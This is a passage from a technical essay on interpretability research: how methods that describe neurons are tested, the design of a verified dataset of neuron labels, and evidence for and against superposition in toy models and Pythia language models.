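It is also hard to predict which models will be difficult to diagnose. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which is meant to make a behaviour harder to find, lowered the success rate in two of eight comparisons with the oracle, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods by how hard they were to diagnose also changed between behaviours and sometimes between base models.

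All of the models are small and their behaviours are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to large models that deceive people. The methods also search for a behaviour and don't describe individual neurons. Still, if researchers use a single recipe to train known functions into neurons, the results may depend more on the recipe than on the method under test.

### Whether results carry over to learned functions

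Wentworth's worry about toy problems applies in some form to everything in this section. People write functions for concepts they can name and choose behaviours they can recognise. A network trained on text learns whatever helps it predict the text, which may not match anything a person would think to write down.

Jonas and Kording reply that if a method can't explain a simple processor, there is little reason to expect it to work on a brain. They accept that the two are very different, but the processor is in most ways the easier case, since it is small and deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and allows any experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about SAEs. They call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on real models, where this may be only roughly true.

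This is a good argument, but it works only if the known case is at least as easy as the real one in the respects that matter to the method. *FIND* shows how this condition can fail. GPT-4 scored low on the concept functions largely because it had to find its own inputs. An explainer working on a real neuron is usually given the excerpts that activate it most, so the real case is easier in this respect, and the low score is little evidence about how well the usual procedure works.

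*SynthSAEBench* may be harder for an SAE than a real language model is, if real features overlap less or occur together in more helpful patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose how many features there are, how much they overlap and how often they occur together, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. The main evidence that the benchmark is realistic is that it reproduces several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs recover features well despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but recover features poorly. These patterns persisted when the researchers varied the correlations, the hierarchy and how often features were active. This supports using the benchmark to compare types of SAE, but an SAE that scores an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic data won't necessarily score 0.88 on a language model.

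When a method is tested on known functions, its successes are less likely than its failures to carry over to functions that aren't known in advance. SASC's accuracy fell from 88 to 67 per cent just because its phrases came from the wrong dataset, and the activation oracle's fell from 41 to 16 per cent when the models learned the same behaviours by distillation. Even in these tests, people had chosen the right answer and could state it in a few words. A function that no one chose could easily be harder to identify.

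Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many different ways, and the same advice would apply to neurons. A method that did well on written functions, compiled programs and output neurons would be more credible than one that had passed a single kind of test, because these cases are artificial in different ways. But adding more kinds of known function can't guarantee that any of them will capture the features of real networks that nobody has thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these "unknown unknowns" and say they are their most important limitation.

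## What a labelled dataset of neuron functions would need

Tests on functions that people design can expose a bad method, but they can't show how well a method describes what a network has learned on its own. Measuring that requires gold-standard labels for neurons in trained networks, meaning descriptions verified well enough to treat as ground truth. Several large collections of neuron descriptions exist, but none has labels of this kind.

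### Existing collections

Two of the collections cover every neuron in a language model. OpenAI called its descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons imperfect when it released them, and most have low scores. Choi and colleagues spent about $0.046 on each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or $21,000 in total. They chose each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on 25 excerpts, including the 20 with the highest activations, so a high score mostly shows that a description fits the neuron's strongest activations. The annotator who wrote their 100 human descriptions was trying to raise the same score, so those descriptions aren't an independent check.

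Other researchers already use these descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the Transluce collection to classify neurons active on moral prompts, and acknowledges that it did not verify the individual descriptions on those prompts.

Neuronpedia began as a game in which volunteers explained neurons and voted on each other's explanations, and later became a research platform for SAE latents. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 200 randomly chosen Neuronpedia latents from one layer of Gemma-3-27B. For 155, the top-activating excerpts had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 22 had inaccurate descriptions, which left 23 latents, or 11.5 per cent of the sample, with both a coherent pattern and an accurate description.

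That figure comes from a single SAE, and the check covered only top excerpts, so other layers could be better or worse. Meng and colleagues responded by having a language model filter out bad descriptions. They inspected 50 of the remaining descriptions and found them generally sound, but they say the filtered descriptions are not established ground truth, because they are still inferred from activating examples.

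The closest thing to a human-labelled dataset of neuron functions is MILANNOTATIONS, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022). It contains descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it, which comes to roughly 500 hours and $4,900 for the whole dataset.

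The three people often disagreed. Their average agreement, measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts, was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. Some descriptions differ only in wording, such as "the legs of animals" and "upper portion of animal legs" for the same unit. But another unit was described as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", which would lead to different predictions about a new image.

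Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that when they used MILANNOTATIONS as the reference, labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any of the explainers they tested. They concluded that the dataset is unreliable as ground truth.

A brief arXiv search in October 2026 found no released set of verified human labels for neurons in a language model. A small or obscure one may exist, but the researchers who would benefit most, such as Meng and colleagues, still work without one.

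### Choosing the neurons

Researchers who want to compare layers or models need a random sample of neurons, because people would otherwise tend to label the ones that are easy to describe. The choice of sample can change results considerably. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe SAE latents and measured how often a judge thought its descriptions agreed with filtered descriptions from Neuronpedia. The best version agreed for 80.5 per cent of latents from the beginning of the dictionary but only 56.1 per cent of latents sampled from all of it, although both sets had passed the same strict filter. The SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, whose training favours the first part of the dictionary, so testing only latents from that part would have made the method look 24 percentage points better.

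The sample should have the same number of neurons from each combination of layer and model size. A reasonable design would take six layers, at the same relative depths, from each of three models in one family, which gives 18 groups. Using one family, such as Pythia, keeps the architecture and training text nearly constant, so a difference between sizes is less likely to have another cause. The dataset should also record each neuron's chance of selection, so that researchers can calculate averages for a whole layer even if the sample over-represents some kinds of neuron.

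### What a label should contain

Labels should cover weak activations as well as strong ones. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on 20 tokens and 1 on another 5,000, the 20 strongest tokens account for 200 of the 5,200 units of total activation, or about 4 per cent. A description based on those 20 could miss nearly everything the neuron does. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered. Annotators should therefore see examples from the full range, and randomly chosen ordinary text.

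This would also make the definition of the top examples less important. Bai and colleagues chose images by average activation over the whole image, but thought peak activation would have been fairer to a competing method. They knew of no choice that would suit every method.

A label also has to allow for several functions. In Llama, a neuron's positive and negative activations can have different meanings. Choi and colleagues show one neuron that activates most positively on text about the east and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. They also found "bible" neurons that activate on text unrelated to the Bible. Annotators who have to choose a single function may write a vague label that covers everything or a precise one that covers only part of the neuron's behaviour.

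Annotators should also be able to answer "no function found". Annotators for MILANNOTATIONS were warned that the highlighted regions might show several different things, but were still asked to summarise everything in one sentence. Annotators would probably use the "no function found" answer often if language-model neurons resemble the latents that Meng and colleagues inspected. The dataset should record how long the annotators spent and which examples they saw, because failing to find a function doesn't prove that there isn't one.

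Each neuron needs one label for what activates it and another for its effect on the output, since the effect is often hard to infer from what activates the neuron. An annotator who has studied only excerpts that activate the neuron should leave the output label blank.

Annotators should write each label as a set of tests that a computer can run. A list of sentences with an expected activation for each token would settle cases that a description leaves open, such as whether "names of months" includes "May" when it is someone's name. Tests also make it easier to grade an explainer's answers. Meng and colleagues' judge compared the wording of two descriptions and accepted a description that was broader or narrower than the reference, so "sharks" would count as correct for a neuron that responds only to tiger sharks. A test with pictures of other sharks would show that "sharks" is too broad.

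The best tests change one attribute of the input at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute and used them to check which latents match human-annotated concepts. Of the metrics they evaluated, only their matching procedure and the score based on it reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The equivalent for text would be two sentences that differ by one word, such as "In June we rested" and "In spring we rested".

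For the tests to be repeatable, the dataset must also specify the model weights, the tokenizer, any special tokens at the start of a text and the exact version of the code. Chen had to infer which version of the scoring code Neuronpedia had used, because its list of dependencies did not specify one.

### Verifying a label

Annotators can easily find a pattern in the examples they have studied that doesn't hold elsewhere, so they need to test each label on text they haven't seen. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds inputs from a proposed concept and checks whether they activate the neuron. This can show that a label is too broad, but a label that is too narrow would pass, because the test only uses inputs that fit the label. To find what a label has missed, annotators also need to collect new text that activates the neuron and check how much of it fits the label.

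An output label requires evidence from an intervention, such as setting the neuron to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. With thousands of neurons, some changes will look significant by chance. If researchers tested 4,428 neurons at the usual 5 per cent level and none had the effect in its label, about 221 would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the same criticism of interventions on SAE latents and argues that researchers should control the share of false discoveries among the results they report. A neuron that fails the test should be labelled "no effect found" rather than "no effect", because other neurons may perform the same function.

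At least three people should label each neuron independently, and the dataset should keep all their answers, because a majority vote would discard useful information. If two people write "birds" and one writes "feathers", the third may be right, and testing the neuron on a picture of a feather duster would help to settle the disagreement. If no available test can distinguish the two descriptions, the dataset should list both as possible.

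### Keeping the test fair

Once researchers publish labels, others will train explainers on them. Meng and colleagues trained theirs on up to 48,000 descriptions from Neuronpedia. Choi and colleagues put examples from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles into their explainer's prompts, so the puzzles can no longer test that explainer fairly. The dataset therefore needs a public part for practice and a private part for testing, and an organisation that holds the private labels and runs the tests for others. Labels written as tests also help, because the organisation can regularly replace the test sentences without studying the neurons again.

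Every score should appear next to the best score from an explanation-free rule, as Chen recommends. The rules tested should include giving every neuron the same description. Testing that rule on MILANNOTATIONS might have revealed the problem with "depictions" before anyone used the dataset to compare explainers.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for the invented month neuron introduced at the beginning. In this example, the neuron also activates weakly on closing brackets in computer code, to show how the dataset would handle an unrelated function. All the numbers are invented.

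| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Number 2,071 in layer 24 of a 48-layer model, with the exact weights, tokenizer and code version |
| Selection | One of 492 neurons in a random sample from the layer's 6,400 |
| Input function 1 | Names of months: activation of about 3, or about 6 directly after a number |
| Input function 2 | Numbers that could begin a date: about 1 |
| Input function 3 | Closing brackets in computer code: about 0.5 |
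| Should activate the neuron | "In June we rested" (3 on "June"); "She left on 4 March" (1 on "4", 6 on "March") |
| Should not activate the neuron | "You may go"; "They march at dawn"; "In spring we rested"; "On Monday we rested" |
| Output function | Makes a year more likely as the next token after a month |
| Output test | On 200 new dates, setting the neuron to zero lowers the average probability of the correct year from 0.40 to 0.31; doing the same to a similar neuron leaves it at 0.40 |
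| Mechanism | No claim, but "93 March" gives 6 on "March", so the number need not be a possible day |
| New text | 388 of 400 texts that fit the input functions activate the neuron; the functions account for 372 of 400 activating texts from across the range |
| Disagreement | Two annotators wrote "names of months" and one wrote "dates"; only the third noticed the brackets |
| Simulation score on random text | 0.81 with this label, 0.03 with another neuron's label, 0.05 with the best explanation-free rule |
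| Access | Private test set |

Writing the tests forces the annotators to be more precise. For example, the second function is better described as "numbers that could begin a date" than as "day numbers before a month". GPT-style models read from left to right, so the neuron can't respond to a month that the model hasn't reached yet. Its activation on "4" must therefore be the same in "She left on 4 March" and "She left on 4 occasions". A test with "4 occasions" would reveal the error in "day numbers before a month".

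The tests also help with the annotators' disagreement. "In June we rested" contains no full date but gives an activation of 3, so "dates" is too narrow to describe the main function. But the annotator who wrote "dates" was the only one to notice the brackets, and a majority vote would have discarded that observation.

### Correcting a comparison between layers

With labels like these, researchers could find out whether a difference between layers comes from the network or from the method. In the earlier example, a method passed 50 per cent of the neurons in an early layer and 30 per cent in a late one, although half the neurons in each layer had a simple function. Solving the formula from that example for the true share p gives

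p = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

where r is the rate at which the method passes simple neurons (the true-positive rate) and f is the rate at which it wrongly passes others (the false-positive rate). Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Labelled neurons make it possible to measure r and f in each layer.

| | Observed share | r | f | Corrected share |
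|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.50 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.50 |
| Late layer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.30 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.50 |

The difference disappears, because it came entirely from the method's lower recognition rate in the late layer.

The rates have to be fairly accurate for this to work. To estimate a rate r to within d with 95 per cent confidence, the number of neurons needed is approximately

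n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

If r is about 0.8 and d is 0.05, n is 246. For six layers in each of three models, that makes 4,428 neurons.

These 246 neurons must all have a simple function, because r is the share of simple neurons that pass. If half the neurons in a layer are simple, annotators have to label about 492 to find enough, or 8,856 over the 18 groups. If only 22.5 per cent are simple, which is the share of latents in Meng and colleagues' sample with a coherent pattern, the total rises to about 19,700. Accepting an error of 0.10 instead of 0.05 would reduce that total to about 5,000, which seems a better way to begin.

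Errors in r and f also carry over to the corrected share. With 246 simple neurons and 246 others in each layer, the corrected shares would be about 0.50 ± 0.03 in the early layer and 0.50 ± 0.09 in the late one. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a true difference of 20 points between the layers, but not one of five. The error grows as r approaches f. If the method could barely recognise simple neurons, passing 20 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others, the corrected share would be 0.50 ± 0.31, which is almost useless.

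If the labelled neurons are a random sample of the layer, researchers can estimate the share of simple neurons by counting them, without the formula. With 492 labels, the estimate would be 0.50 ± 0.04. The formula is useful when the sample has a larger share of simple neurons than the layer, or when researchers want to correct scores for neurons outside the sample. In the second case, they have to assume that the method works as well on those neurons as on the labelled ones. The measured rates are useful whether or not researchers need the formula, because they show how much of an observed difference is due to the method.

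Published results already need this kind of check. In Choi and colleagues' collection, the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 of Llama and then rises again, whereas OpenAI's scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL. The models may differ, or the procedures may identify neurons' functions at different rates in different layers. Labelled neurons from both models would help decide between these explanations.

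### Agreement between methods as an alternative

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) argues that ground-truth labels are impractical because neurons respond to several concepts, different sets of neurons may learn the same concept, and annotation would be "infeasible to scale to a large set of models and concepts". The paper proposes measuring how far different methods agree instead.

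Fan and colleagues compare methods that start with a concept, such as a part of speech, and rank the neurons in a layer by how closely each is associated with it. A common way to check a ranking is to train a classifier on the top neurons and see whether it can identify the concept. Fan and colleagues show that this is a weak test. In BERT, a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 95 to 98 per cent for neurons chosen by four of the methods.

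Their first alternative, AvgOverlap, takes the top neurons from each method. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets chosen by two methods, their overlap is

o = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

For example, two sets of ten that have eight neurons in common contain 12 different neurons, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with all the other methods. The second alternative, NeuronVote, gives each neuron more points the higher the methods rank it and combines the points into a single ranking. It then measures each method's overlap with the top of that ranking.

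On parts of speech in BERT, Probeless scored highest on both measures, with 0.269 on AvgOverlap and 0.532 on NeuronVote. This method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on words that belong to the concept and on other words. Random rankings scored 0.021 on both measures, so the methods agree far more than they would by chance, which is good evidence that their rankings reflect something in the activations.

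Methods can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the neurons that matter for a concept are numbers 3 and 4. Two methods choose 1 and 2, and a third chooses 3 and 4. The two wrong methods each have an AvgOverlap of 0.5, and the right one has 0. This could easily happen with similar methods, and three of the six that Fan and colleagues compare train the same kind of linear classifier with different penalties on its weights.

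A method can also choose different neurons from the others without being wrong. The Gaussian method had the lowest AvgOverlap of the six, at 0.086. It chooses neurons one at a time, each time adding the one that helps most in combination with those already chosen. If two neurons carry the same information, adding the second helps little, but a method that scores neurons separately would rank both highly. The two methods measure slightly different things, so both results may be correct.

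Fan and colleagues' objections to labelling are strongest against a dataset that lists every neuron involved in a concept, because several different lists could be equally good. A dataset that labels a random sample of neurons doesn't need such lists. Whether a particular neuron activates on "June" has a definite answer, even if many other neurons also activate on it, and a neuron with three functions can have three labels.

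The objection about scale is partly right. MILANNOTATIONS shows that people can describe 20,000 units for a few thousand dollars, but verified labels would take much longer than 30 seconds each. If three annotators each spent half an hour on every neuron, a dataset of 4,428 neurons would take about 6,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person, which a small team could manage. The larger dataset of 19,700 neurons would take one person more than 17 years. Nobody could label every neuron in a large model this way, but a sample is enough to measure how often a method is right.

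### Old labels, easy neurons and the choice of unit

Labels describe one version of one model, and researchers will soon want to study a newer one. The old labels remain true of the old model, so researchers can still use them to compare methods, but a method's success rate may not carry over to the new model. For example, strongly negative activations are common in Llama, but GPT-2 XL would be a poor test of how an explainer handles them. A small set of new labels for each new model would reveal the worst failures. With 50 simple neurons, an estimate of 0.8 for r has a margin of error of 0.11, which is small enough to detect a drop to 0.5.

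The objection that people will label only the easy neurons is harder to answer. Annotators can study a random sample of neurons and still fail to understand the hard ones. When Bai and colleagues compared versions of their own method, they excluded neurons that raters found uninterpretable. Two ratings for each of 200 neurons should have produced 400 evaluations, but they report 276. OpenAI points out that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for, in which case giving annotators more time wouldn't help.

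These missing labels would also affect the correction. Suppose 10 per cent of the neurons that annotators mark "no function found" actually have a simple function. The method passes many of these neurons, correctly, but researchers count each one as a false positive. If q is the share of such neurons and the method recognises them as well as other simple neurons, the formula gives

corrected share = (p − q) / (1 − q)

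When p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the result is 0.44, which is the share of neurons whose functions the annotators can find rather than the share that have a function. If q is the same in both layers, both results are 0.44 and the comparison is fair. But if annotators miss more functions in the late layer, so that q is 0.25 there, the late layer's result falls to 0.33, and the human labels create a false difference between the layers, as the automated method did.

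The best response is to measure q instead of assuming it is zero. Researchers could mix in neurons with known functions, such as synthetic ones, and count how many of those functions the annotators recognise. They could also have experts spend several hours on a random selection of the neurons marked "no function found". Neither approach can reveal a function that nobody can recognise, so claims based on the dataset should be limited to functions that people can find in a stated amount of time.

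The most basic objection is that neurons may be the wrong thing to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, and notes that attention heads are often polysemantic too. If features are directions across many neurons, careful labels might mostly be long lists of unrelated functions. The dataset would also be much more expensive. If only 5 per cent of neurons had a simple function, annotators would have to label about 4,900 neurons, over three-quarters of a layer in GPT-2 XL, to find 246 simple ones.

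One practical advantage of neurons is that the architecture defines them. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the same neuron, but training a new SAE produces a new dictionary, and labels for the old latents may not apply to it. Choi and colleagues say that good neuron descriptions have been useful for understanding models without the extra work of training SAEs. The format of the sample entry would work just as well for an SAE latent or any other direction, if the dataset stores the direction itself. It would therefore make sense to label a smaller sample of latents from the same layers, using the same annotators and text. Researchers could then compare neurons and latents directly instead of assuming that one of them is the right unit.

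## Testing hypotheses about neuron function and superposition

The usefulness of neuron labels depends partly on whether the superposition hypothesis is true. Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition, though researchers often treat them as a sign of it. Labelled neurons could help distinguish the possible causes, although some tests also need labelled directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

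Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model, a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is less than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of constants called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − outputᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

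Suppose a model represents three equally important features in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, but they can be 120 degrees apart. If each has length 1, the overlap (dot product) between any two is cos 120°, or −0.5. With zero bias, the model gives the following outputs.

| Input x | WᵀWx | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
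| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because ReLU removes the negative overlap. When two features are active together, it outputs 0.5 for each. Three equally active features cancel out, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input.

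This arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are seldom active together. To see why, let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the average, p, for the third. This has an expected error of p(1 − p).

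| Probability that a feature is active | Error with three shared directions | Error with one feature left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

When each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 65. When each is active more than one-third of the time, sharing increases the error. Sharing requires the nonlinear step, ReLU, because without it the overlaps would cause errors even when only one feature is active. The linear version of the model learns only the m most important features.

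Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. This shows that networks can learn superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

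### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has a neuron for every feature. Suppose two neurons represent features A and B, where A activates only the first neuron and B only the second. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic because each responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, since 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly, even when they are active together.

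Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that we should define superposition by directions, not by how neurons respond. In their definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover all the features to a chosen accuracy.

A rotation like this is harmless in the residual stream, where no set of axes is special. But neurons inside a layer apply a nonlinear step, and a ReLU would turn B's −0.71 into zero. Elhage and colleagues call such a layer's axes a privileged basis, because the nonlinear step makes features more likely to align with neurons. They add that features often don't align, so rotation is still a possible explanation for these neurons, but a less natural one.

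*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has ample neurons. If two features happen to start on the same neuron and never occur in the same input, sharing it does not hurt performance, so training does little to separate them. For example, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs would share a neuron (1,000 × 999 / 2 / 10,000), although about nine-tenths of the neurons would be unused.

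A neuron may also look polysemantic only because its description is too narrow. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in Pythia models that activated on the names of particular types of athlete. Most of these neurons responded to anything about the athlete's sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on these titles, and the rest were on section titles. An annotator who started with "titles of papers" might record section titles as a second function, although "titles" covers both.

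*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that words with several meanings confound measures of superposition. If a neuron activates on "bank" in texts about money and texts about rivers, it may represent two concepts, or it may just respond to the word.

The choice of text can create the same impression. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual dimensions of BERT's final layer, which it calls neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

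These patterns don't show that the neurons have several functions. Two annotators both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, even if the network doesn't use that direction for anything. An annotator who studied all four collections could record several functions for a neuron that has none.

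### What superposition predicts

Suppose researchers had labelled every function of every neuron in a layer. If the layer uses superposition, we would expect the labels to show four patterns.

| Prediction | Evidence against it | What neuron labels can test | What also needs labelled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct functions than neurons | A thorough search finds no more functions than neurons | The number of functions | Whether the network can tell the functions apart |
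| The same function spread over several neurons | Most functions activate only one neuron | How many neurons respond to each function | Whether the neurons jointly represent one feature |
| More sharing among rare features | Sharing is unrelated to frequency | How many other functions a rare function's neurons have | How much of a dimension each feature gets |
| Less sharing among features that occur together | They share neurons as often as in shuffled labels | Which functions share a neuron | Whether their directions are at right angles |

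No single row is decisive. Several have exceptions even in the toy model, and some also follow from rival explanations.

#### Counting functions

Adding up the functions in every neuron's label would overcount, because one function can appear in several labels. Counting each appearance as 1/s, where s is the number of neurons that have the function, corrects this.

In the 120-degree example, let the directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds only to the last two. Neuron 1 contributes 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and neuron 2 contributes ½ + ½ = 1, giving three functions in two neurons. In the rotated example, each neuron contributes ½ + ½ = 1, giving two functions in two neurons. The counts differ even though all four neurons are polysemantic.

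Researchers could estimate this count from a sample. If annotators have written each label as a set of tests, a computer can run the tests on all 6,400 neurons in a GPT-2 XL layer to find s. If the sampled neurons contributed an average of 1.8 to the count, the estimate for the layer would be about 11,500 functions.

A high count is still not enough, because annotators could raise it by dividing "names of months" into twelve functions. The functions must also be distinguishable to the rest of the network. If a layer's only neuron has activation f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are independent features that are either 0 or 1, then either feature alone gives an activation of 1, and later layers cannot determine which was active. No decoder can explain more than half of the variance in either feature. It would be better to describe this neuron as having one function, "either f₁ or f₂".

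If a neuron's activation is f₁ − f₂, it is 1 when only the first feature is active and −1 when only the second is. Shi and colleagues show that a decoder with a ReLU then explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, where p is the probability that each feature is active. This is 0.99 when p is 0.01. They also show that a linear probe explains only half of the variance, however sparse the features are, even though the neuron represents both. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

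#### Spread over several neurons

Labels can show that 20 neurons respond to athletes, but not why. The neurons may be copies of each other, or each may respond to a different sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neurons are active together. If only one activates for each athlete, "athlete" is probably a collection of narrower features. This check doesn't work when a concept combines several features. A model might represent a living female footballer by activating separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". A probe would then need all three neurons to recognise her, although none of them is in superposition.

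#### Rare features and features that occur together

In the toy model, five features formed a pentagon, and making one of them rarer gave it less space. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model stopped representing it. The rarest features may therefore be missing from a model rather than sharing more of their space with other features.

If researchers know the directions, they can measure sharing precisely. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets:

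Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes i itself. Each feature in the 120-degree example has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, so the three together use up the two dimensions. The paper finds that many features get either a whole dimension or none, depending on their importance. A rare but very important feature might therefore have its own dimension, so a test of rarity would also have to account for importance.

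Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together tend to be at right angles, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. If the layer doesn't have enough room, features that occur together lie side by side or merge into one. The prediction of less sharing therefore holds only while the layer has room to separate them.

Annotators' mistakes could distort both tests. If they merge "athletes" and "stadiums" into "sport", they will count two features that often occur together as one, and the labels will wrongly appear to support the hypothesis that such features don't share neurons. Annotators can also easily miss rare functions. Someone who reads 400 random excerpts of 64 tokens has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing a function that occurs once in a million tokens. The labels would then understate how much rare features share neurons.

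Accidental sharing could also produce both patterns, because features that rarely occur together interfere little when they share a neuron. Unlike superposition, it can happen when there are fewer functions than neurons, so comparing those two numbers is the best way to tell them apart. Retraining the network from a different random start would also help. Accidental pairs should mostly change, whereas pairs in superposition may be more likely to recur, because Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share.

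Another test is to label the neurons in networks that differ only in width. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), wider models had more monosemantic neurons, and a large fraction of neurons were monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features. A layer with some monosemantic neurons can therefore still be in superposition.

#### Why small overlaps are hard to detect

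It might seem easier to look for superposition by measuring the angles between a few labelled directions. But for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap need only be

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

For three directions in a plane this is 0.25, which means an overlap of 0.5 in size. For 19,200 features in 6,400 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.01. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.0125, so a small error in estimating either direction could hide the effect. Finding more separately recoverable features than there are dimensions would be stronger evidence, since their directions couldn't all be at right angles.

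### Evidence from language models

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing these predictions on individual neurons. They trained sparse probes, which predict a feature from at most k neurons, for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature closely.

Many individual neurons in early layers distinguished compound words, such as "social security", almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of the words. The test used 21 compounds whose parts mean something different on their own. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases.

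For "social security", they found three such neurons in one layer. Adding the neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose, for example, that each neuron has an activation of 5 on "social security", 8 on one other phrase that differs from neuron to neuron, and 0 on everything else. The total is then 15 for "social security" and at most 8 for anything else, even though none of the three neurons could identify the phrase alone.

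This is good evidence that a feature can be spread over several polysemantic neurons. It doesn't directly show that the layer has more features than neurons, because the 21 phrases are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues plausibly argue that a model needs to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the first quarter of layers, as their idealised model of superposition predicts. This evidence is less direct because it depends on that model.

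In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appeared to respond to a single kind of context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8 per cent but barely affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. The neurons seemed monosemantic, but the researchers stress that this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to find.

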